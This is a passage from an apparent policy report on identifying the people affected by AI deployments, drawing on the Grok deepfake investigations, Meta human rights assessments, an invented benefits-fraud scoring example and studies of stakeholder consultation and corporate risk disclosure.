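X said in its 2025 report that all its products go through safety checks before launch, and that it assesses in advance any feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. But according to Vergnolle, none of its first three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. AI Forensics found that X discussed generative AI in general without naming Grok. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere.

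X may have done an internal assessment that it never published. The Commission is investigating, among other things, whether X did one for Grok and sent it to the Commission before launch, as the Act requires. EDRi has already concluded that there was no meaningful assessment. The risk was foreseeable. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that people on X were asking Grok to undress women, and MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* calls such imagery a well-documented danger of generative AI.

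Vergnolle argues that X had no right to leave Grok out of its risk assessment, because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34. This seems right for the Grok account that posts pictures on X. If a company could decide which of its features to assess, it could exclude everyone harmed by a feature by not mentioning that feature.

**What the authorities have done.** Regulators moved quickly to open cases but have been slower to decide them.

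| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation into the images |
| 8 January | The Commission tells X to keep its documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation into X; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation into xAI |
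| 15 January | X announces measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, opens its own |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 2 December | An EU ban on AI "nudification" takes effect |

The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. But Grok could still make sexualised images on 20 January, and those from Grok.com were far more explicit than those on X. In June, Grok.com still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes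 sexuels non consentis* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists gender-based violence and harm to people's mental and physical well-being among the subjects of the investigation. These cover the people in the pictures, whether or not they use X. The Commission had announced no decision by early December. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual turnover.

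Ofcom is enforcing a different law, the Online Safety Act. In February and March 2026, its researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom then set aside the part of its investigation concerning X's duties to protect children from harmful material, after X fixed a fault in its age checks (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The investigation still covers illegal images of children and adults. As of mid-October, Ofcom had made no findings and planned another update before the end of the year.

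The Online Safety Act describes some of X's duties as preventing people from *encountering* illegal content, which protects viewers. But a woman shown in a fake nude is harmed whether or not she ever sees the picture. She fits better under the Act's duty to reduce the risk that people will use the service to commit serious offences, because sharing such an image is an offence against her.

Coverage also differs between the standalone Grok website and X. Ofcom (2026) says it cannot investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, because the Act mostly excludes images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. The exceptions are images that users can share with one another and pornographic images, for which the service must check ages. AI Forensics describes a similar gap in the Digital Services Act. The same picture of a woman may therefore count in one assessment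 and not in another, depending on which version of Grok made it. The ICO may be in a better position, because it is examining how both X and xAI used personal data, and people in photos have data protection rights even without an account.

The new EU ban under the AI Act also focuses on the person depicted. It prohibits AI systems that make sexually explicit images or videos of an identifiable person without their consent, and it covers child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven, since 81 members of the European Parliament have warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework for it. An assessment should cover more than the ban does. AI Forensics gives the example of an image edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which could humiliate her without being sexually explicit.

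In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other lawsuits blame the company itself. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both sides. The children in the images are affected parties no matter who wins these lawsuits.

### Two human rights assessments of Meta

Before the Digital Services Act, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) carried out assessments for Facebook, now Meta, that started from human rights rather than from users. BSR used the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, under which an assessor goes through internationally recognised rights and asks whose rights the company may affect. Under this method, someone attacked by a mob after a rumour spreads on Facebook counts as affected even if they have never used it.

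For the 2018 assessment of Myanmar, BSR staff visited the country twice and spoke to Facebook employees and about 60 affected people and other stakeholders. They concluded that people were using Facebook to spread hate speech and incite violence offline, but that the links between Facebook and actual violence were not fully understood. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this use of its platform. It hired more reviewers who spoke the languages of Myanmar, and in 2021 it adopted a company-wide human rights policy, as BSR had recommended.

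The critics' main objection is that the assessment gave too little attention to the people who suffered most. Metcalf and colleagues, as described earlier, found that BSR barely mentioned genocide and left out the flight of the Rohingya to Bangladesh. Visiting Myanmar was also a poor way to hear from people who had already fled. The assessment came a year after the worst violence, so it could not prevent it. A method that includes non-users in principle can still miss them if the assessor goes to the wrong place or arrives too late.

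BSR's 2022 report on Israel and Palestine covered the fighting of May 2021. It followed a recommendation from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. BSR examined Meta's policies and data and consulted affected people and civil society groups. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content, relative to the number of its users, and too little harmful content in Hebrew. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A contractor's employee had also mistakenly added the al-Aqsa mosque hashtag to a block list.

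BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, and therefore the ability of Palestinians to share what was happening to them. People without accounts can be affected too. A family without Facebook may depend on a neighbour's posts to learn which street is dangerous, and threats that Meta fails to remove can endanger people who never see them.

BSR described the bias as unintentional. Palestinian and international rights groups replied that they had been warning Meta for years, so the company could no longer call the results of its inaction an accident. Meta committed to 10 of the 21 recommendations, agreed to part of four more, said it would study the feasibility of six, and declined one. It also said that publishing the report did not mean it agreed with the findings. The critics have the better argument about responsibility, but the dispute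 makes little difference to deciding who was affected, since people lose the same things whether or not the harm was intended.

### How an auditor can include non-users

An auditor should begin by listing every feature the company launched during the year and comparing the list with the risk assessment. Anyone who did this would have easily noticed that Grok was missing from X's reports. For each feature, the auditor can then go through the four groups of risks in Article 34 and write down which people without an account might be harmed.

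The next step is to sample the feature's outputs and record who appears in them as well as who requested them. For a tool like Grok, the auditor would note whether each image seems to show a real person, whether that person seems to be a child, and whether the original photo came from someone else's account. Sampling the requests also helps, because they often show that the person pictured had no part in the decision to make the image. But the auditor still can't prove from an image and its request that the person didn't consent.

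Auditors can also use complaints to find affected people. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content, including people without accounts. An auditor can test whether the form works without logging in, then draw separate samples of reports from account holders and from others, and compare how quickly the company responds to each group. These samples will leave out anyone who doesn't know about the content or has given up on complaining. If the company doesn't record whether the person reporting has an account, the auditor should ask it to start doing so.

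Helplines hear from some of the people who never contact the platform. In Britain these include the Revenge Porn Helpline for adults and the Internet Watch Foundation, which takes reports of child sexual abuse material. An auditor could ask such organisations what kinds of people contact them about a particular platform, without asking for names. X uses StopNCII.org, a service that turns a person's intimate image into a digital fingerprint so that participating platforms can block copies. People without an account can use it, but a fingerprint of one fake image won't necessarily match another.

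Auditors can use test accounts to find a danger before there are any victims. They can ask the tool to alter photos of adult volunteers who have agreed to the exact test, and see whether it refuses. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal in Britain to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent, and no auditor may make sexual images of children to test a filter. To check the risk to children, auditors have to rely on the company's records, tests with harmless images and the organisations authorised to handle illegal ones.

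It is usually enough for auditors to learn what kinds of people appear in a sample of images and how the images were made, and to give those people a way to come forward. Trying to identify everyone would be a mistake because it would require searching for their faces, and a woman who wanted the picture forgotten might then have to deal with an auditor as well.

The auditor also has access only to data from the service under audit. If a user makes an image on Grok.com and emails it to the victim's employer, no sample of posts on X will contain it. An auditor who learns of such a case from a helpline can report that the risk extends beyond the platform, but can't measure how often this happens.

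## Setting limits and estimating numbers

The invented city began with 24 candidates, and a search for more non-users, downstream agents and neighbours could easily double that. If the benefits office had 120 hours for its assessment and divided them equally among the 24, each would get five hours. That is more than it needs for employers, who occasionally answer requests for records, and too little to find out whether suspended payments lead to evictions. Listing "everyone in the city" would be accurate but wouldn't help the office decide whose risks to study first or whom to write to.

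### Ways to limit the list

An assessor can start with likelihood, but a probability depends on how they define the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of such days or that it will rain for about 40% of today.

Suppose the city investigates 250 households a month and finds nothing wrong in three-quarters of them. The chance that one monthly score leads to a mistaken investigation is then about 1 in 320. Over the two years of the deployment, the city would make 4,500 mistaken investigations. If it never investigated anyone twice, a household's chance of being mistakenly investigated would be 7.5%. An office that wanted a short list of affected people could quote the monthly figure. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimates under several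 definitions, and these should always include one for the whole deployment.

Another possible limit is how directly the deployer brings about the harm. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which BSR used to assess Meta, distinguish harms that an organisation causes, harms it contributes to, and harms linked to it only through a business partner. The OECD's guidance on responsible AI, from February 2026, adds that a contribution must be substantial. In one of its examples, a company provides worker-monitoring software to a university for a study of productivity, and the university also uses it on its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the company did not substantially facilitate the harm, because it had no reason to expect this use. That seems fair to the company, but the staff have still lost some privacy. Causal closeness therefore helps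 to decide who should remedy a harm, but the two questions for ending a chain of effects work better for deciding whom to list as affected.

A deployer may also want to focus on harms it can prevent. *Guidance on National Action Plans on Business and Human Rights* (UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, 2017) advises governments to focus on the most severe violations and those where they have the most leverage when they must set priorities. The city has a lot of leverage over its debt collection agency because it writes the contract. It has little over a landlord who evicts a tenant for late rent, but it could prevent the late rent by continuing to pay during an investigation.

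The United Nations interpretive guide to the Guiding Principles recommends that an organisation with no influence over a partner that does harm try to gain some and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. An organisation that lacks control over a partner therefore has reason to reconsider the deployment, but it can't easily justify leaving the people harmed off the list of those affected.

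Legal thresholds are the easiest to apply, but legislators wrote them to decide who has a duty or a claim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that Article 27 of the AI Act does not require an assessment for every cloud contract or data-centre investment. The Act also lets providers and deployers take some systems out of the high-risk class if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. That decision does not change whom the systems affect. A deployer should mark which parties the law requires it to consider, then keep the others on the list for as long as the facts justify it.

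### The UN test of severity

Severity deserves the most weight. Under the Guiding Principles, it depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and irremediability (the limits on restoring people to at least as good a situation as before). According to the United Nations guide, a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, and money counts as a remedy only if it can restore what people lost.

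*Guidance on HRIA of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020) grades the scope of harms in human rights impact assessments (HRIAs). A harm gets the highest grade if it reaches more than 20% of the population in the area or more than half of an identifiable group. The group threshold matters for minorities. In the guidance's example, a harm reaches only 0.1% of a platform's users, but those users make up 25% of a religious minority, and the 25% is the more relevant figure.

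The table shows the grades for three harms in the city if 20 households, or 48 people, lose their homes after a mistaken suspension.

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household loses its home | High, because eviction can damage people's health | Low | High |
| The city suspends a payment for six weeks by mistake | Middle, because the household depends on the money | Low | Low if the city repays it quickly |
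| The city stores water readings for every home | Low, if nobody misuses them | High | Low, because the city can delete them |

The 48 people who lost their homes should come before the 144,000 in scored households whose water readings the city stores, because each of the 144,000 suffers only a slight loss of privacy, however large the total. Ranking the groups by expected risk can give the opposite order. Gasiola and colleagues define expected risk as the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms. If losing a home counts as 1,000 and the loss of privacy as 1, the evictions total 48,000 and the privacy losses 144,000. If losing a home counts as 5,000, the evictions total 240,000 and come first. Nobody has a way to measure which severity number is right.

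Numbers still matter. If two groups face equally grave harm, the city should normally start with the larger one. Slight harms can also build up in the same person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health a little. The city should therefore consider everything that happens to a household together, such as three investigations in a year, before it calls any single harm slight.

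Sources differ on how much the likelihood of a harm should count. The United Nations guide says a severe harm should not get lower priority just because it is unlikely, while the OECD judges significance by both severity and likelihood. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first, because it bans some uses of AI no matter how rarely they would do harm.

Severity can't be the only test, because someone can imagine a death resulting from almost any deployment. An investigator might run over a pedestrian on the way to a home visit, for example, but the risk is the same as for any other car journey. Kernell and Veiberg offer a more workable approach, ranking harms by severity and using likelihood as a second consideration when there are too many severe harms to deal with at once. Even with this approach, the assessor should ask for some reason to think that the deployment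 makes the harm more likely.

An assessor can also misjudge how serious a harm is. In an example from the United Nations guide, damage to land that an indigenous community doesn't farm may look minor to a company but not to the community. Similarly, a home visit that an official regards as a mild inconvenience may seem more serious to a refugee whose home the police used to search.

### Four tiers

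The city can use severity to decide whom to study first, but the list's other uses have their own limits. The tiers below are therefore organized by use, and a party can belong to several.

| Tier | Who belongs in it | Examples in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Anyone whom the deployment could harm by a route the assessor can describe, unless the harm is trivial | Scored households, lodgers, landlords, new applicants |
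| Consult | Parties who face severe harm and large groups who face moderate harm, through a proxy if necessary | Claimants whose hours change weekly; people who do not claim, through food banks |
| Notify individually | People the city can identify and who could use the information | Every scored household, with a fuller letter to those under investigation |
| Offer a route to complaint or compensation | Anyone may complain; compensation goes to people who have suffered a loss | A household with a mistaken suspension, a neighbour upset by an investigator's questions |

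A household with a low score belongs in the third tier but not necessarily the second. A short paragraph in its yearly benefit letter would be enough notice, and might prompt someone to correct an old wage record. People who decide not to claim belong in the second tier but not the third, because the city has no list of them.

The city should move parties between tiers when it learns new facts. Landlords start in the first tier, but if a survey shows that most tenants fall behind on rent within six weeks, the city should consult landlords too. If the city decides not to buy the water data, lodgers who appear in no other record may no longer get individual notices. If it starts to log how long new applicants wait, it can write to those whose first payment is late. A family that was entitled only to an explanation becomes entitled to compensation once the city finds that the family's payment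 stopped by mistake.

A deployer can also move people up a tier by removing a safeguard. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, removed a check against payroll records from a scheme that stopped Child Benefit for some families after data wrongly indicated that they had emigrated. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) links that decision to a lack of experienced staff. The National Audit Office thought HMRC was right to look for new methods but found that staffing problems had contributed to its errors, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026).

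HMRC was matching data and may not have used AI, but the same could happen with a scoring system. Households with unusual but honest records would face a much greater risk if the city's caseworkers stopped reviewing high-scoring cases before referring them, so the city should consult those households before making that change.

### How many people the city affects

To decide how many letters, interpreters and complaint handlers it needs, the city has to put numbers on its list. Suppose that in the first round the system flags 3% of the 60,000 households, or 1,800, and that caseworkers refer all of them to investigators. At 250 investigations a month, the round takes a little over seven months. The number of people the city investigates by mistake is:

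households × share flagged × share of flags that are wrong × people per household

If a quarter of the flags are correct, the city wrongly investigates 1,350 households. At an average of 2.4 people per household, that is 3,240 people. If half of the flags are correct, the figures fall to 900 households and 2,160 people.

| | A quarter of flags correct | Half of flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who use the system | 40 | 40 |
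| People in scored households | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| Households flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Households wrongly investigated | 1,350 | 900 |
| People in those households | 3,240 | 2,160 |
| People in wrongly investigated households per caseworker | 81 | 54 |

To plan, the city needs all three figures, because it has to train the 40 users, inform the 144,000 people the system scores and be ready for complaints from the 3,240. Most of the people scored will never hear from an investigator.

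Doubling the share of correct flags reduces the number of people in wrongly investigated households by only a third and does not change the number of people whose data the city processes. The table also leaves out the people in correctly flagged households, 1,080 in the first case and 2,160 in the second. They are affected too, particularly the children, and a correct flag may mean only that someone made an honest mistake on a form.

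The share of correct flags is the hardest figure to know in advance. In a pilot of an algorithm for checking housing benefit, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found that two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. After three years in use, the share was only one in three, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The invented city would expect to wrongly investigate 600 households using the pilot's figure, but 1,200 using the later one. A deployer with only a pilot to go on should therefore publish a range and hire enough complaint staff for the worse end.

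### Counting errors

Each figure in the table has a unit and a period, and reports of real cases often mix them up. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) gives a three-year total of more than 200,000 people, but bases it on a share of "claims". If each claim covers a household, the number of people living with the consequences is probably higher. Big Brother Watch, by contrast, describes hundreds of thousands of innocent people facing reviews every year.

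Morning Star reports that the HMRC case involved about 23,000 families. A family that receives Child Benefit has at least one adult and one child, so at least 46,000 people were affected. A count of "23,000 people" would leave out at least half of them, including all the children if it covered only claimants.

Adding up overlapping groups, by contrast, inflates the count. Suppose the 3,240 people include 1,400 children and 900 people in homes where the adults speak little of the official language, with 400 people in both groups. Simple addition counts those 400 twice, so the two groups together contain 1,400 + 900 − 400 = 1,900 people. The city should use the corrected total for its budget but keep a separate line for the 400, since a child may have to interpret for a parent during an investigator's visit.

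An average can hide a group that is harmed much more often than others. Across all 60,000 households, the city wrongly investigates 1,350, or 2.25%. Suppose 1,500 households have hours that change every week, and 450 of the wrongful investigations fall on them. Their rate is 30%, while everyone else's is about 1.5%. By Kernell and Veiberg's grades, the harm to this group has middling scope, but the overall rate would put it in the lowest grade.

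The figure of 2.4 people per household is also an average. If the system flags larger households more often, because they have more earners whose wages can vary, flagged households might average 3.5 people. The 1,350 mistakes would then affect 4,725 people.

Any calculation that starts with the 60,000 households leaves out people who never applied. Suppose new claims fall from 500 a month to 470 after the city announces the system, and stay there for two years. Those 30 fewer claims a month add up to 720 missing households, or about 1,730 people. The system may not have caused the whole fall, but leaving the line blank would amount to an estimate of zero, so the city should record "between 0 and 1,730" and the reason for the range.

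### The dispute over thresholds

Deployers would like a fixed limit so they know when they have done enough. This is reasonable, because without a limit a critic can always name another group, and a careful deployer has no more protection than a careless one. The OECD accepts that there are practical limits and expects effort in proportion to an organisation's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm.

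New York City has tried a numerical limit. Its Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit if an employer uses certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of that group the software selects by the share for the group with the highest rate. One contributor to the city's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* asked for clear rules so that companies would know which auditing tools comply.

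After comments from employers, developers, advocacy groups and others, the city let auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

This limit makes statistical sense. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution about rates from very small samples, such as the groups of four in one of the city's examples. But the limit can also exclude the group with the lowest impact ratio. In another example, in *The Rules of the City of New York*, that group is Native American or Alaska Native women, with a ratio of 0.789. An auditor could leave them out because they are only 17 of more than 2,500 applicants. If the software had selected one more of them, their ratio would have risen to about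 0.90. The auditor can't tell from these figures whether the software treats them unfairly, which is a reason to investigate by other means, such as reading the 17 applications.

Critics of thresholds worry about people whose harm is hard to measure, whatever the size of their group. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a loss of privacy may leave no visible evidence, and that tracing effects far downstream is expensive. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider or deployer picks the method that gives the lowest risk estimate. For example, someone who estimates probabilities only from recorded cases has an incentive to keep few records, because an unrecorded harm gets a probability of zero.

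A cautious estimate avoids that result. Suppose the city followed 100 wrongly investigated households in a pilot and none lost its home. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no losses among 100 households. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,350 households would lose their homes. The city can't rule out a 3% rate until it has followed more households.

Leaving the choice entirely to the deployer has also drawn criticism. The law firm Freshfields notes that the OECD's guidance does not prescribe which AI risks companies should put first. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the guidance useful but regrets that it fails to identify many of the risks to people and the environment.

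A numerical threshold is a poor way to decide who counts as affected, because it can exclude people who are seriously harmed but about whom there is little data. It is sensible to use one when deciding which statistics are worth calculating.

### A record of exclusions

New York's rule partly solves this problem. An auditor who leaves out a small group must justify the decision and still publish the number of applicants in the group and the rate at which the software selected them or scored them favourably. The auditor must also report the number of people whose category is unknown. In the city's example, that is 250 people, about 9% of all applicants and far more than the 2% limit.

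A deployer can do the same for its list of affected parties. For each group it considered but left out, it should record how the deployment could affect them, the estimated number of people, the reason for leaving them out, the evidence and what would change the decision.

| Party left out | Reason and evidence | What would put them back |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the data centre | The city's share of the health damage is about $4 a year | The city becomes a major customer of one site |
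| Employers who answer requests for records | About 300 employers at 20 minutes each, from five phone calls | Employers become reluctant to hire people on benefits |
| Other taxpayers | Less than $1 a year each, from the project budget | The system costs much more than planned |
| Pedestrians near a home visit | The same risk as any other car journey | Investigators have to rush to meet a daily target |

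This gives deployers some of the predictability they want. The city can show an auditor or a court what it considered and why it stopped there, and officials who assess its next system can start from the same reasons. It also gives critics something to challenge. An employers' federation that disagrees with the figure of 20 minutes can send a better one, and a group that is in neither document knows the city overlooked it.

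Governments have done little to encourage companies to explain their priorities. The Guiding Principles tell businesses to deal first with harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. Of the 19 countries' national plans covered in *Guiding Principle 24*, an archived Global NAPs page, only Norway's addresses this, and its main advice is that companies should explain the reasons for their priorities.

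The record does not stop a deployer from giving bad reasons. It can also expose people if it is too exact, since neighbours may identify "two families who speak Tigrinya" in a small district. For groups that small, the city can publish a range and show the exact number only to the auditor. Entries should otherwise be specific enough for an outsider to test, which rules out "too few to matter". An outsider could check an estimate based on calls to employers, for example, by telephoning five more.

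## Checking whether a list is too narrow

A record of exclusions covers only the groups a deployer thought of. Someone else has to look for the groups the deployer missed, and it helps to know where lists usually fall short. Nobody seems to have compared a large set of finished lists with independent accounts of whom the systems affected. The available studies cover related questions, such as whom developers consult, which risks companies report to investors and how public bodies carry out their assessments.

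### Whom developers consult

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders to share out decision-making power, and 22 said it would help developers anticipate risks.

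The team then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so the answers describe experience more than intentions. While 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved them. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but 4% had involved members of the public. By contrast, 58% had involved typical end users.

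Some practitioners who involved non-users may not have had a system that affected non-users. But even if they all did, about two-thirds of the practitioners whose systems affected non-users involved none. By the same calculation, six in seven practitioners whose systems affected the public involved no members of the public.

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small. Of the 130 practitioners, about 42 had a system that affected non-users, and about 14 had involved non-users. Suppose 8 of those 42 had involved non-users, compared with 6 of the other 88. The rate would be nearly three times as high (19% against 7%), but the difference would probably not be significant after the usual correction for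 testing three groups.

The researchers recruited people through their own online networks and a paid survey platform, so the percentages don't represent the whole industry. Most respondents were men, and most were based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it. Practice in the rest of the industry may therefore be worse.

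Leaving people out of a consultation is also different from leaving them off the list. A practitioner who says that a system affects non-users has already thought of them. The survey can't show whom practitioners failed to think of, and the 68% who did not report an effect on non-users may include some whose systems affect a great many non-users. Leaving people out of a consultation can still make the list too narrow, because those who take part can name others.

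### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, a standard called financial materiality. Under impact materiality, a company would also report risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires both. Defenders of the financial standard argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will hear about it anyway.

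Allmendinger and colleagues tested that argument on the incidents they had collected. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. The team sorted these incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into the same 24 types of risk. In half of the incidents (950), the company had not disclosed the incident's type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

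Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. They also disclosed it less often when an incident harmed more people, leaving it out for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

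Two language models from the same developer, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding. On 100 incidents, Opus's coding closely matched a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 if two coders always agree. The two models agreed less with each other about who had suffered the harm, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83. The undisclosed share also depends on the categories used. It falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad types of risk instead of 24, and to 26% if a company's mention of any AI harm counts as disclosure.

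Filings are an imperfect test of whether a company's list is too narrow, because companies write them for investors. A company could keep a thorough internal list of affected people and lawfully leave most of them out of its filings. A very large company may decide that a harm is too small to matter to its shareholders, which may be why Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed the relevant risks. The 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of lists that are incomplete.

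Companies had disclosed the risk type for 383 incidents involving the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, but for 245 of these, the matching passages named only the company itself as harmed. This is probably the most useful result for someone checking a list, because it shows that a document can describe a risk correctly and still omit the people who would suffer from it.

Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of the incidents where they provided the system, but in only 24% of those where they merely deployed it. The overall share of incidents with no such disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it hardly changed for social system harms.

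### Assessments by public bodies

Canada publishes its Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so outsiders can compare them with what people say about the same systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a system that sorts temporary visa applications from people abroad. Officials rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically but only an officer can refuse anyone. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, which leaves officials little room to describe the people affected.

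The researchers also collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Roughly 5% were in discussions about these visas. People wrote about weddings, job offers and visits from parents. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but officials had refused them once and she feared another refusal would hurt their chances later. An assessor who thinks only about applicants would miss her, because the applicants are her parents.

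The Reddit posts show that waiting can be a serious harm in itself and that it affects relatives. But Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and the posts describe the whole visa process, so they can't show that the sorting system caused any particular delay or refusal. Das and colleagues add that automatic approval mainly speeds up simple cases, so people with complicated cases may wait as long as before.

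The Canadian government's website had 26 assessments when CECU wrote its 2025 report, six years after the requirement began. Drawing on Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024), CECU reports that their quality has improved but still varies. Teams with a mix of expertise produced better assessments.

Canada also has a public register of 409 federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) lists the main fields in each entry, including the system's primary users, developer and data sources, but none of the listed fields is for the people the system affects. Since 86% of the systems are for internal use, the "primary users" must usually be government employees. Although a register is not an impact assessment, a field for affected people would make it more useful to anyone looking for missing groups.

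*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a Dutch tool for public bodies. Facilitators from Utrecht University and a government IT team guided the discussions, which were meant to take about five hours in total. Almost all the organisations chose an algorithm they had already developed or put to use.

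The review lists about 50 kinds of participant, from data engineers to privacy lawyers, one of which is "Citizen". Some organisations doubted that a citizens' panel would add anything. When organisations didn't know whom to invite, the facilitators told them to choose employees who could answer the questions. This produced a good mix of professions, but employees who can explain an algorithm are seldom the people it is used to assess.

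These facts only show who attended, and the lists may have been better than the attendance suggests. Straatman and colleagues did not review the lists, and the university generally had no access to the completed documents. The organisations also volunteered and chose their own cases, so the most controversial algorithms were probably missing.

CECU thinks well of guided pilots like these. It found that assessments with less supervision, such as some data protection impact assessments and the risk reports of large online platforms, tended to define the scope narrowly, particularly in the private sector. CECU based its report on documents and interviews with ten experts, and didn't count how many assessments were too narrow. It cites a similar complaint from Spain's data protection authority, which said in its report for 2021 that organisations were treating data protection assessments as a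 formality.

### Why lists come out narrow

Money is part of the explanation. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand their needs (58%), and practitioners mostly meant the needs of users and customers. Only 11% wanted to give the people affected a say. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but managers cared only about whether there would be bad press.

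Allmendinger and colleagues see a similar pattern in the filings. Companies disclosed discrimination and privacy risks, which people can complain or sue over, much more often than harms to the public, which hardly anyone can complain or sue over. If people get listed because they can complain or sue, legal duties should make lists longer. The survey gives this some support. Only 28% of practitioners said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it among their most important reasons.

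The list also depends on who decides whom to involve. Practitioners most often named the development team (44%), senior executives (35%) and the legal department (35%) as the ones who decide, and they could name more than one. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% named a researcher who studies users. Developers and lawyers know the product and the contract, but they seldom know what happens on a home visit.

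Consultation also tends to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen after the company has settled what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or with affected non-users. Someone who tests a nearly finished fraud system can point out a confusing screen, but it is probably too late to object to its use of water meter data.

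Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the Dutch pilots involved mostly public bodies and still included few outsiders. It is also hard to say which cause matters most, because the survey and interviews record how practitioners see their own work, and none of these studies changed one factor, such as when people were consulted, to see whether the list improved.

### Tests for a finished list

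A reviewer who did not help draw up the list can check it for each of these failures. Each check takes a few minutes if the deployer has kept good records.

| Test | Warning sign | Failure behind the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross out everyone who uses, builds, buys or runs the system | Few entries remain | Practitioners involved end users far more often than non-users or the public |
| Find the affected groups that nobody consulted | The deployer gives no reason | Most practitioners whose systems affected non-users involved none |
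| Ask who suggested each entry | Every entry came from the project team | The Dutch review names one kind of participant from the general public among about 50 |
| Compare the date of the list with the date of the design or purchase | The list came later and changed nothing | Almost all the Dutch pilots concerned existing algorithms |
| Read who suffers each harm | It is the deployer, through fines or bad publicity | For 245 of 383 disclosed incidents, the filings named only the company as harmed |
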